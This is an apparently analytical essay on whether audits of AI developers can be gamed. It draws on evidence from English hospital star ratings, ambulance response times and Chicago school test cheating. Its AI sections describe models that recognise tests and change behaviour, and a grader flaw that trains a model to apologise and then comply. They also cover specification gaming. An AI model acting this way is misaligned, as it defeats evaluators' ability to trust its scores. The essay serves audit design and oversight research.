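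The weak point is deciding which targets are hard to manipulate. LSE lists ambulance response times as an example, but also mentions evidence that ambulance services gamed their ratings. Bevan was also defending a system he had helped to develop while working for the NHS regulator. Gubb compares targets with good management, but regulators and ministers can't order good management or trust among staff the way they can order a hospital to report its waiting times next month.

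Bevan has the better argument when a regulator faces organisations that have ignored a serious failing for years. His conditions would still exclude many possible items on an AI checklist, including the refusal item, which fails both. The date a developer reported an incident is easy to verify, but the date it discovered the incident is less so.

### A checklist that surgeons read aloud

A checklist can sometimes address the poor communication and teamwork that Gubb complains about. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm who the patient is and which operation they are about to perform, and count the sponges at the end.

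Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The researchers also recorded how often staff took all six basic safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges.

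| Hospital | All six measures taken, before | After | Complications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| All | 34.2% | 56.7% | 11.0% | 7.0% |

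Hospital 5 had the largest fall in complications but scored zero on the combined measure both times. Its staff almost never recorded an examination of the patient's airway, so they never completed all six items. But they went from giving antibiotics correctly in 30% of cases to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. An auditor who looked only at the combined score would have reported no progress there.

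The study had no control group, so something other than the checklist may have contributed to the results. Haynes and colleagues accept that staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching, although the results held whether or not an observer was in the room. Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader, support from its administrators, training, and information about its own weaknesses. Three hospitals also changed where staff gave antibiotics.

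Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared operations before and after hospitals adopted the checklists and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications. One likely explanation is that a government can make staff complete a form more easily than it can make them reorganise their work or speak up to a surgeon. Another is that hospitals in a rich province had less to gain. In the eight-hospital study, deaths at the four hospitals in high-income countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop too small to rule out chance, though their complications did fall significantly.

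A second study from King County comes closer to isolating the effect of the checklist format itself. In 2005 the health department gave inspectors a checklist for critical violations and left them to recall the others from memory, as before. Ho, Sam Sherman and Phil Wyman examined 15 violations whose definitions had stayed the same, across 95,087 inspections. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that the checklist had no appreciable effect on what inspectors cited, and that the sample was large enough to rule out even moderate effects. But making a violation more prominent had a pronounced effect. They suspect that checklists help by simplifying the work and concentrating on the greatest risks.

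The surgeons and inspectors were not trying to pass an audit, so these studies provide little evidence about gaming. They are still relevant to what a checklist audit can achieve, because when a regulator adds an item to a list and verifies that it was ticked, the item may be ticked without anything else changing.

### When to make the rules specific

Some advocates of specific rules for AI agree that it is too early to adopt many such rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators of frontier AI should begin with broad principles and make the requirements more specific as knowledge matures. At first, a regulator might require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities by suitable methods. Once researchers agreed on which methods worked, the regulator could specify the test and the pass mark.

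The surgical checklist includes a mature item, which calls for antibiotics within the 60 minutes before an incision. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which correct antibiotic use reduced wound infections by 33% to 88%. Nobody has comparable evidence that refusing 95% of 500 requests reduces harm. On this view, a regulator should wait for such evidence before fixing the number, but could meanwhile set precise rules for simpler matters such as reporting deadlines.

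The best objection, based on Goodhart's law, is that evidence about an AI test may not stay valid once the test becomes a rule. An antibiotic given at the right time works just as well after a regulator puts it on a list, but a refusal test may become less informative. Before making such a test compulsory, a regulator would need to know how well it predicts safety among developers who are trying to pass.

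## Whether AI differs from a school or a hospital as a subject of audit

Schools and hospitals respond to an audit through their staff. An AI developer does too, but it also submits a product whose answers can depend on who seems to be asking, whereas the temperature of a restaurant's refrigerator doesn't depend on who measures it.

Some researchers think gaming is worse in audits of AI than in any older kind of audit. Others think software is easier to audit than people, because auditors can copy it and test it as often as they like. A third group thinks the company is the real auditee, so the evidence from hospitals and schools applies directly.

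### How a safety score can mislead

Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 96% of the requests in Harm-500, the invented test set. The figure could mislead because of selective reporting, if the developer chose which version of the model to submit, which runs to count or which results to publish. Other possible causes are test-directed training, which fits the model to a known test or to similar material, and evaluation awareness, in which the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

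An auditor could try to separate these by measuring refusals in several ways. The figures here are invented.

| Measurement | Refusals | Likely reason for a drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report on Harm-500 | 96% | |
| Auditor's own run of Harm-500 on the model as sold | 94% | Selective reporting |
| New requests of the same kind | 90% | Test-directed training |
| The same new requests, without signs of a test | 82% | Evaluation awareness |

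With 500 requests per line, the drop from 96% to 94% could easily be luck, since the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The drop from 90% to 82% is too large for that.

The last measurement is necessary because a model may still recognise a held-out test as a test. If it recognises both sets, it could get the same misleading score on each. But it is difficult to remove the signs of a test without changing the request. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests an "urgent sign that our evaluation scenarios need to be made more realistic".

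Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports an informal experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when told that safety researchers would review its response. Another model, qwen3-235B, became 22 points more likely to refuse. Telling a model that it will be reviewed is a crude substitute for the model's own suspicion, but the result is a reason not to assume that awareness biases an audit in a particular direction.

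Selective reporting is the same in AI as anywhere else. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes two audits of AI systems in the Global South. A funder published one, but the institution that commissioned the other suppressed it, although its findings were more alarming. Training an AI system for a test closely resembles what the Texarkana contractors did when they taught pupils the answers to the final test.

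Evaluation awareness has only a partial counterpart in other kinds of audit. People often behave better in front of an inspector, and Volkswagen's cars could detect an emissions test, but only because engineers had written software to do it. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company planning it or knowing about it.

### Adaptation with no person in between

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that a lack of human involvement makes AI unusually prone to gaming. For a school to game an exam, someone has to work out what the examiners reward, design lessons around it and get teachers to deliver them. Any of these steps can fail, and people often ignore even obvious ways to raise a score. In AI, a test can feed directly into the reward a model is trained to pursue.

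The refusal item shows how this could happen. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grading program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose the grader counts any answer that begins with an apology as a refusal, and the developer also rewards the model for being helpful. At first, a few answers happen to begin with an apology and then give the harmful instructions. They get both rewards, so they become more common. Eventually the model apologises and complies almost every time, and its refusal score is close to 100%, even if nobody at the company noticed the flaw in the grader or decided to exploit it.

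This is a problem for Bevan and Hood's account, in which gaming stays small if most of those being measured are "saints" or "honest triers". A company staffed entirely by saints could still produce this model, and their honesty would help only if they discovered what had happened.

An auditor normally tests a model whose weights, the numbers set by training, are fixed, and answering 500 questions doesn't change them. Gasser and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is still going on. Lasting adaptation happens in training, and people decide what goes into that. A developer can keep the test and its grader out of training but may still pick the version of the model that scores best.

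However, a model with fixed weights can still game a task if it reasons before it answers, because it can find a loophole as it reasons. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in a task more often when they used more reasoning effort, though the effect varied considerably in size between models.

If Gasser and colleagues are right, scores on published tests should increasingly exceed scores on held-out tests, even at companies where nobody meant to game anything. A gap alone would not distinguish AI from schools, because Texarkana's pupils would presumably have shown one too. The gap would have to open faster than in schools, perhaps between one version of a model and the next, or open without anyone intending it.

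They also list warning signs that a test is losing its value, including sudden near-perfect scores, a shrinking spread between the best models, gains that don't appear in real use, and test material in the training data. The first two are weak evidence of gaming, because real improvement would also push scores toward 100% and leave little room for a spread.

### What an auditor can do to a model

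The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has studied racial discrimination by both people and software. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), he recalls how he and Marianne Bertrand covertly tested employers by answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés. They set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited months for results. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, but this average did not show which firms had discriminated.

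His later study, of an algorithm that helped allocate health care, did not have to be covert. He and his colleagues in effect queried the algorithm hundreds of thousands of times about what it would do with a given patient. They found that it used health spending to measure sickness and so underestimated the needs of black patients, on whom society spends less. They could also build a prototype that corrected the error, whereas correcting a similar error in a hiring manager's judgment is much harder.

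Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an auditor can learn what an algorithm will do by running it, though not by reading its code. The auditor can change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes. A manager may not know whether the same change would have altered their own decision. This kind of audit only works if the law requires developers to keep the training data and other components for auditors to examine.

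Repetition also makes an audit of refusals more precise. If an auditor draws n new requests at random and the model refuses them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 3/n of such requests. This is because a model that answers a share p of such requests has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of refusing all n, and that chance falls to 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. With 500 requests the limit is 0.6%. With 30,000, which is more emergencies than any inspector could put a hospital's staff through, it is 0.01%.

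But the calculation covers only the kinds of request that the auditor thought to include. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that no finite number of questions can guarantee a model's behaviour without further assumptions. They distinguish several kinds of access, which would help an auditor of the refusal item in different ways:

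| Access | What the auditor receives | Use in checking refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any input | Trying new requests in large numbers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Finding refusals that were nearly answers |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Searching systematically for inputs that defeat the refusals, and seeing whether a little retraining removes them |
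| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Checking whether the 500 requests were in the training data and whether the developer left out bad results |

Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data and internal test results, is the most useful against selective reporting and test-directed training. White-box access, which covers a model's weights and activations, could help auditors detect evaluation awareness, because the model's output may not show that it has identified a likely test.

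Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six models with public weights could tell when they were being tested. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or a test. The researchers averaged the differences in internal activity between paired prompts to get a pattern they could look for in other prompts. At the best point inside each model, this pattern ranked a real user's prompt as more "real" than a test prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written responses to test prompts showed no sign of this awareness.

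An auditor who read only the responses would miss the difference. But 70% is far from reliable, and the real and test prompts also differed in topic, style and length. A difference in internal activity also doesn't show that a model acts on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises stronger evidence from Hua and colleagues' own experiment. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. However, they knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it.

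The main obstacle is getting access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets it and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing it or facing legal threats. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers or work at its offices, as international nuclear inspectors work on site. OpenAI's agreement to let Goodfire analyse models during training is a move in this direction.

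If models are easier to audit, two auditors who run the same tests on the same model should agree much more often than King County's food inspectors did. Auditors with deeper access should also find serious failures that auditors with less access miss in the same model. If deeper access seldom changed the verdict, its cost and security risk would be hard to justify.

### The company as the auditee

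An AI model's developers, not the model itself, apply for a certificate and lose sales without one. They also choose what to train it on, which version to submit and what to publish. Even Kleinberg and colleagues, who are optimistic about auditing software, say that regulating algorithms means regulating the humans who build them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that companies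 may have an incentive to keep models just under such a threshold, which would resemble the crowding that Bevan and Hood describe in hospitals. They suggest using a company's total spending on AI research or computing power instead, though companies could crowd below a spending limit too.

Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to examine the whole company, including its governance records and how it allocates computing power, and to interview its staff. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best that current practice achieves, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Ball, Ramakrishnan and Casper co-wrote that proposal, so studying the company and looking inside the model are not really competing approaches.

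Many weaknesses of AI audits also occur in other industries and do not depend on what a model can recognise or learn. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems made from several components, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied significantly.

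If the company is the real auditee, results should cluster at thresholds, and scores should fall when someone other than the company chooses which model and which results to examine. Companies with the most to gain from a pass should also show the largest gaps between published and held-out tests. A company with nothing to gain from a high score would best distinguish this view from Gasser and colleagues'. The older evidence gives no reason to expect gaming there, but Gasser and colleagues would still expect it if the test fed into training.

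Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem to explain by the company's motives alone, but it is unclear how often it changes a model's behavior. One study cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that reasoning models behaved much the same after saying they were being tested. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests.

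The uncertainty is already affecting audits. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests but doubted the results could provide much evidence, because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, explaining in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that the model had often recognised the scenarios and had probably done so silently in other cases. That is a good reason not to publish a misleading score, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders could not check it without seeing the test records.

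## Were the higher scores real? Hospitals, ambulances and school tests

In England's health service and Chicago's schools, scores rose quickly after officials began to punish bad results. Researchers later compared those scores with patient surveys and repeat tests, and searched the records for signs of tampering. They found cheating in both places, but also gains too large for cheating to explain.

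### What a bad star rating cost

From 2001 to 2005, England's star ratings gave each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) zero to three stars a year. Ambulance trusts joined in 2002. The rating depended mainly on a few key targets. One target for ambulances was to reach 75% of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A service that reached fewer than 65% in time got six penalty points, which meant zero stars.

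*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how hospitals with zero stars were publicly shamed. The health secretary called the 12 hospitals that got none in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the Sun, a newspaper with a circulation of over 3 million, gave two pages to the bosses of nine zero-rated hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!" Nurses at one zero-rated hospital demanded changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. By contrast, trusts with three stars won public praise and more freedom from central control.

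### Shorter waits in the official record

The official figures improved dramatically, according to Bevan and Hood's paper and their shorter article from the same year, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006).

| Measure in England | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spending over four hours in an emergency department | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April to June 2004) |
| Patients waiting over 9 months for planned admission | 185,000 (March 1998) | 41 (March 2005) |
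| Patients waiting over 12 months for planned admission | 67,000 (March 1998) | 24 (March 2005) |

The other countries of the United Kingdom did not adopt star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody on England's waiting lists had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients on the lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some outside evidence supports the English figures. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found that shorter stays in emergency departments had made patients more satisfied, even though more people were using the departments. But much of the data came from the trusts themselves, whose managers could lose their jobs over the results.

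### What patients remembered

Patients have no stake in a hospital's star rating, so surveying them is one way to check the hospital's records. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had.

In the patient survey, the share who stayed longer than four hours fell from 31% to 23% over two years, or by about a quarter. The official share fell from 23% in 2002 to 4% in 2004/05, or by more than four-fifths. The starting dates do not match exactly, but together the figures suggest that waits did get shorter, though by much less than the hospitals reported.

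A survey can't show why the two counts differ. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or start counting earlier than the hospital does. The National Audit Office found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time, and some of their computer systems were more than ten years old. Hospitals could also improve the official figure without recording anything false. Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, found that many hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when the government measured performance. Patients who came in then probably did leave sooner, but their waits were a poor guide to waits during the rest of the year.

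Other responses were closer to outright deception. One target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, so that nobody would spend the night on a trolley. Some hospitals moved the trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds.

Auditors also examined waiting lists directly. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and that three of them had done so for about three years or more. Some of the changes were made by junior staff following an incorrect procedure, while others looked deliberate. At five of the nine trusts, the adjustments were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at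 three.

Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed their figures at between 7% and 33% in the studies they cite. The lower figure matches the three trusts out of 41, and the higher comes from ambulance services. These percentages don't measure how much of the national improvement was false, because a trust that altered ten records counts the same as one that altered a thousand. A later Audit Commission report, based on checks at 55 trusts, is more useful on that question. It concluded that reporting errors were not large enough to undermine the national trends. However, the Commission was checking the accuracy of the data, so its conclusion doesn't cover hospitals that reported accurate figures for an unrepresentative week.

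### The spike at eight minutes

In 2000–01, before the star ratings covered ambulances, only 3 of 32 services met the eight-minute target, and the worst reached 42% of category A calls in time. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 met it.

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, which then regulated the quality of NHS care, found that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" some response times from more than eight minutes to less than eight. The inspectors then analysed records from every English ambulance service and found signs of the same practice in about a third of the services.

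Response times normally form a fairly smooth curve, so if many calls take between seven and eight minutes, slightly fewer should take between eight and nine. The inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00, then extended it to predict how many calls would take from 8:01 to 9:00. Suppose they predicted 200 calls, with a margin of error of 30, and the service recorded only 110. A shortfall of 90 is unlikely to be due to chance, particularly if the records also show a spike just before eight minutes. The most likely explanation is that someone changed the times.

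A spike can also have an innocent cause. One service had a spike at every whole minute because staff entering times by hand had rounded them. Nobody would cheat to turn a time of 5:50 into 6:00, so the inspectors blamed poor record-keeping.

Even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by an estimated 6% at most, while the largest gains since 1999 were around 20%. Altered times therefore can't account for most of the improvement at the services that gained the most.

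But this test detects only changes made close to the cut-off. A service that started its clock 30 seconds late on every call would shift the whole curve and leave no spike. There would also be no spike if staff waited to see how long each call had taken and then downgraded the late ones to a less urgent category. Services had plenty of room to do this, since the share of emergency calls they classed as category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues were reclassifying calls, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

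The inspectors may have missed some cases. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS fraud investigators, a government audit found that 6 of 31 ambulance trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category after the job was over. The inspectors had named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but a later audit found that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectors' report.

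A cluster of recorded times at a target doesn't always mean that the record is false. Researchers who studied emergency departments found a peak in waiting times at four hours, though it was much less pronounced than the one in the ambulance data. Staff may have hurried to treat or admit patients whose four hours were nearly up. If so, those patients did leave in time, even if sicker people had to wait longer as a result.

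An AI regulator could use the same method for the incident item on the invented checklist, which gives developers 15 days to report. It could plot the days between discovery and report, and look for a pile of reports on day 15 with almost none on day 16. Such a pile might only show that staff work to deadlines, and the regulator would miss a developer that dated every discovery a week late. The method needs many results, such as the thousands of calls an ambulance service answers each year, so it is of little use for the refusal item, where a developer might submit only two models.

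### One target in four countries

All four countries of the United Kingdom eventually set the same eight-minute target for ambulances, but only England tied it to public ratings. Bevan and Hamblin treat this as a natural experiment on whether the threat of shame made ambulance services more likely to meet the target.

| Country | Deadline for reaching 75% | Public star ratings | Category A calls reached within eight minutes |
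|---|---|---|---|
| England | 2001 | Yes, from 2002 | 75% on average from 2003 |
| Wales | 2001 | No | About 50% from 2001 to 2004, and still below 60% in 2005–06 |
| Northern Ireland | 2005 | No | 51% in 2005–06 |
| Scotland | 2007–08 | No | Below 60% from 2004 |

Wales offers the fairest comparison because it had the same deadline as England, while Scotland and Northern Ireland had several more years. Auditors found that using England's definitions would have added only 0.6% to the number of calls Wales classed as category A, the most urgent. The Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England and got worse results. When it missed the 75% target, nobody publicly criticized it. Its target fell to 65% and then to 60%, and it missed both.

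The English and Welsh averages differed by more than 15 percentage points, much more than altered times could have added. But nobody knows how much English services gained from starting the clock late and downgrading calls.

England and Wales differed in more than their use of ratings. Welsh auditors blamed the poor results in Wales on inflexible shifts, old ambulances, failed purchases of equipment and weak leadership. Star ratings might have forced managers to deal with these problems. London's ambulance service had once reached only 40% of its category A calls in time, but reached 75.1% after adopting an improvement plan. But England may also have had better managers. Bevan and Hamblin cite research which found that overall funding did not explain the differences between the UK's health services, although an international comparison of waiting times credited England's success partly to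 large increases in funding.

Hospital waiting times make the case for sanctions less clear. Bevan's defence of targets relied on the early years, when waits fell in England but not in Wales. After 2003, long waits also fell dramatically in Wales and Northern Ireland, neither of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood suggest that England's policy of naming and shaming had put pressure on its neighbours. That is plausible, but the figures fit equally well with the idea that a health service can cut long waits without public shaming. Gaming may also explain part of the improvement in Wales and Northern Ireland.

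The English ratings threatened managers with both shame and dismissal, and Bevan and Hamblin say more research is needed to separate the two effects. They describe an American experiment that tested publicity alone. Judith Hibbard and her colleagues compared Wisconsin hospitals whose results appeared in a public report with hospitals whose managers received the report privately, and with others that received no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers were worried about their reputations. They correctly expected not to lose patients, as the hospitals' market shares barely changed.

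On balance, the comparison suggests that public sanctions sped up real improvements in England. It is weaker evidence that sanctions were necessary, and four countries are too few to rule out other causes.

### Catching teachers who cheat

In 1996 Chicago's public schools attached consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test that pupils already took every year. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades now had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade. If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the school went on probation, and its staff could eventually lose their jobs.

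Pupils' answer sheets stayed in the school until the end of the testing week, and staff were allowed to "clean" them by erasing stray marks, so a teacher could easily change some answers. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for evidence of this in the answers of every pupil from the third to the seventh grade between 1993 and 2000. They did not have the sheets themselves, so they could not check for erasures.

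1. *Look for gains that vanish.* If a teacher changes the answers, the class's scores jump this year and do badly the next, because the pupils never learned the material. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its gain this year (r₁) and by the same pupils' gain the following year (r₂), then calculated r₁² + (1 − r₂)². A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 0.95² + 0.90², or about 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 and then 0.60, which gives about 1.06.

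2. *Look for strange answers.* The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of correct answers on many sheets. Jacob and Levitt therefore searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and their other test scores. They also measured how alike the class's answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

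3. *Estimate how many suspicious classes are innocent.* Some honest classes will have both a vanishing gain and strange answers. To find out how many, Jacob and Levitt looked at classes whose answers were only moderately unusual, where they expected few cheats, and measured how often large, short-lived gains occurred among them. They projected this pattern onto the classes with the strangest answers. The number of classes above the projection is their estimate of cheating.

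Jacob and Levitt concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. More commonly, nearly all the pupils in a class ended the test with the same letter repeated over and over, which suggests that teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so filling in blanks could only raise scores. Jacob and Levitt left this practice out of their estimate, partly because a teacher could defend it as advice on taking tests.

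Jacob and Levitt then tried the method on data where they knew the truth. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, it detected no cheating. When they altered real answers themselves, it flagged the class only 4% of the time if they changed three answers for a quarter of the pupils, and less than 60% of the time if they changed six answers for half of them. When they simulated a good teacher whose pupils had gained just as much honestly, it wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time. Because the method misses many cheats but makes few false accusations, the 4% to 5% estimate is a minimum.

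The best evidence that the method works comes from 2002, when Chicago allowed Jacob and Levitt to choose more than 100 classrooms for a second test. Pupils took it a few weeks after the official one, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. These are the results in reading, in the test's own points:

| Classrooms | Gain from 2001 to the official 2002 test | Gain from 2001 to the retest | Difference |
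|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers, but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | −8.8 |
| Large gain, but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | −2.3 |

The typical gain across Chicago was 14.3 points. The classes most likely to have cheated had apparently gained twice as much, but more than half of that gain disappeared on the retest. Classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept their full gains. An inspector who treated every large gain as suspicious would have accused some of the city's best teachers.

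The classes in the second row had an official gain only a little above average. Jacob and Levitt suspected that weak teachers were cheating to hide how little their pupils had learned, and the retest supports this. Such cheating makes a bad result look ordinary, so a regulator who investigates only outstanding scores will miss it.

The new penalties also led to more cheating. In classes whose past results were one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the rate of cheating by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1% on any one subject test. Classes well above average, which were at little risk of penalties, showed no significant change. Cheating rose even though Chicago did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years.

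### Gains on one test but not another

If only about one class in twenty cheated, cheating can't explain most of a citywide rise in scores. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002, a working paper published in a journal in 2005) examines the rest of the rise. By 2000, Chicago's scores on the Iowa test were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in maths, and about 0.2 higher in reading, than earlier trends predicted. Similar Midwestern cities had no such increase.

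Chicago's pupils also took a state test, which did not affect whether they moved up a grade or their school went on probation. If pupils had learned much more, their scores on this test should have jumped too. In the third and sixth grades, state test scores kept rising, but they had been rising before the policy began, and Jacob found no gain from the policy after allowing for this trend and for results in other Illinois cities. The eighth grade was a partial exception, as scores rose somewhat faster from 1996, especially in reading.

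Jacob's comparison of maths answers to identical questions before and after the policy helps to explain the difference. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 points on more complex ones such as estimation and word problems. The Iowa test emphasised basic skills more than the state test did, so this fits with teachers concentrating on what the Iowa test covered.

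Reading gains were similar across question types but larger towards the end of the test. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth and by 6.7 points in the last fifth. Pupils seem to have kept trying for longer now that the result mattered. Random guessing could explain no more than 10% to 15% of the overall gains. Extra effort on the day doesn't mean that pupils had learned more, but it isn't deception either. The earlier scores may have been too low because many pupils used to give up.

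Schools also placed more low-achieving pupils in special education, which usually kept their scores out of the official results. Leaving out low scores raises the average, but Jacob found much the same gains when he included the omitted scores of pupils who had taken the test.

Gains that appeared on the Iowa test but not on the state test were not necessarily all due to gaming. Illinois replaced the state test in 1999, so the comparison covers only the first two years of the policy, before the Iowa gains peaked. The state test had also mattered more in the past, when newspapers compared schools' results on it every year and Chicago paid little attention to the Iowa test. If teachers switched from preparing pupils for the state test to preparing them for the Iowa test, pupils could have learned more overall without doing better on the state test.

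Whether Chicago's gains were real therefore depends partly on what people wanted the score to measure. The higher scores mostly reflected real improvement in skills such as adding fractions, but considerably less improvement in general mathematical ability.

Anyone who writes a held-out test for the refusal item will face the same problem. If the test consists of new requests on the same subjects as the original 500, a developer that has improved only on those subjects will do well, and will deserve to if the certificate covers nothing else. Requests on other subjects would test the broader claim that the model is hard to misuse. But a low score on those would not prove that the developer had trained on the original 500, just as the state test could not show that Chicago's teachers had cheated.

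## What happened to the work that was not scored

Retests exposed cheating by teachers in Chicago, but they can't detect narrowing, which can happen even when an organisation is honest and its scores are accurate. To find out what happened to the unscored work, a researcher needs records of that work, kept the same way before and after the target was introduced.

Few organisations have records of unscored work. People keep careful records of work that somebody will check, and often start keeping them only when the checking begins, so the work most likely to be neglected tends to have the poorest records.

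### An eye clinic that met its target

In 2003 a parliamentary committee described a large English hospital that had met its waiting-time target for new eye patients. According to Bevan and Hood, it did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

The hospital could have recorded its waiting times for new patients correctly and still have seen fewer returning patients. If both groups need the same doctors and clinic hours, each extra appointment for a new patient means one fewer for a returning patient. In the multitask model, this is the case where two kinds of work compete directly. Returning patients can also have more to lose. HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in England's health service, later found that a national target of 18 weeks from referral to treatment had led hospitals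 to put newly referred patients ahead of follow-up patients. Within eye care, follow-up patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, faced the greatest risk of avoidable sight loss.

The figure of 25 comes from the hospital staff's incident forms, and Bevan and Hood think it is probably too low. Most hospitals could not have produced any figure. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2017) complained that nobody routinely collected data on delayed follow-up appointments, so eye units could not tell how many patients were being harmed. Eye patients then made about 7 million outpatient visits a year in England. Attendances across the UK had risen by nearly 40% in a decade, which would have caused some delays even without a target.

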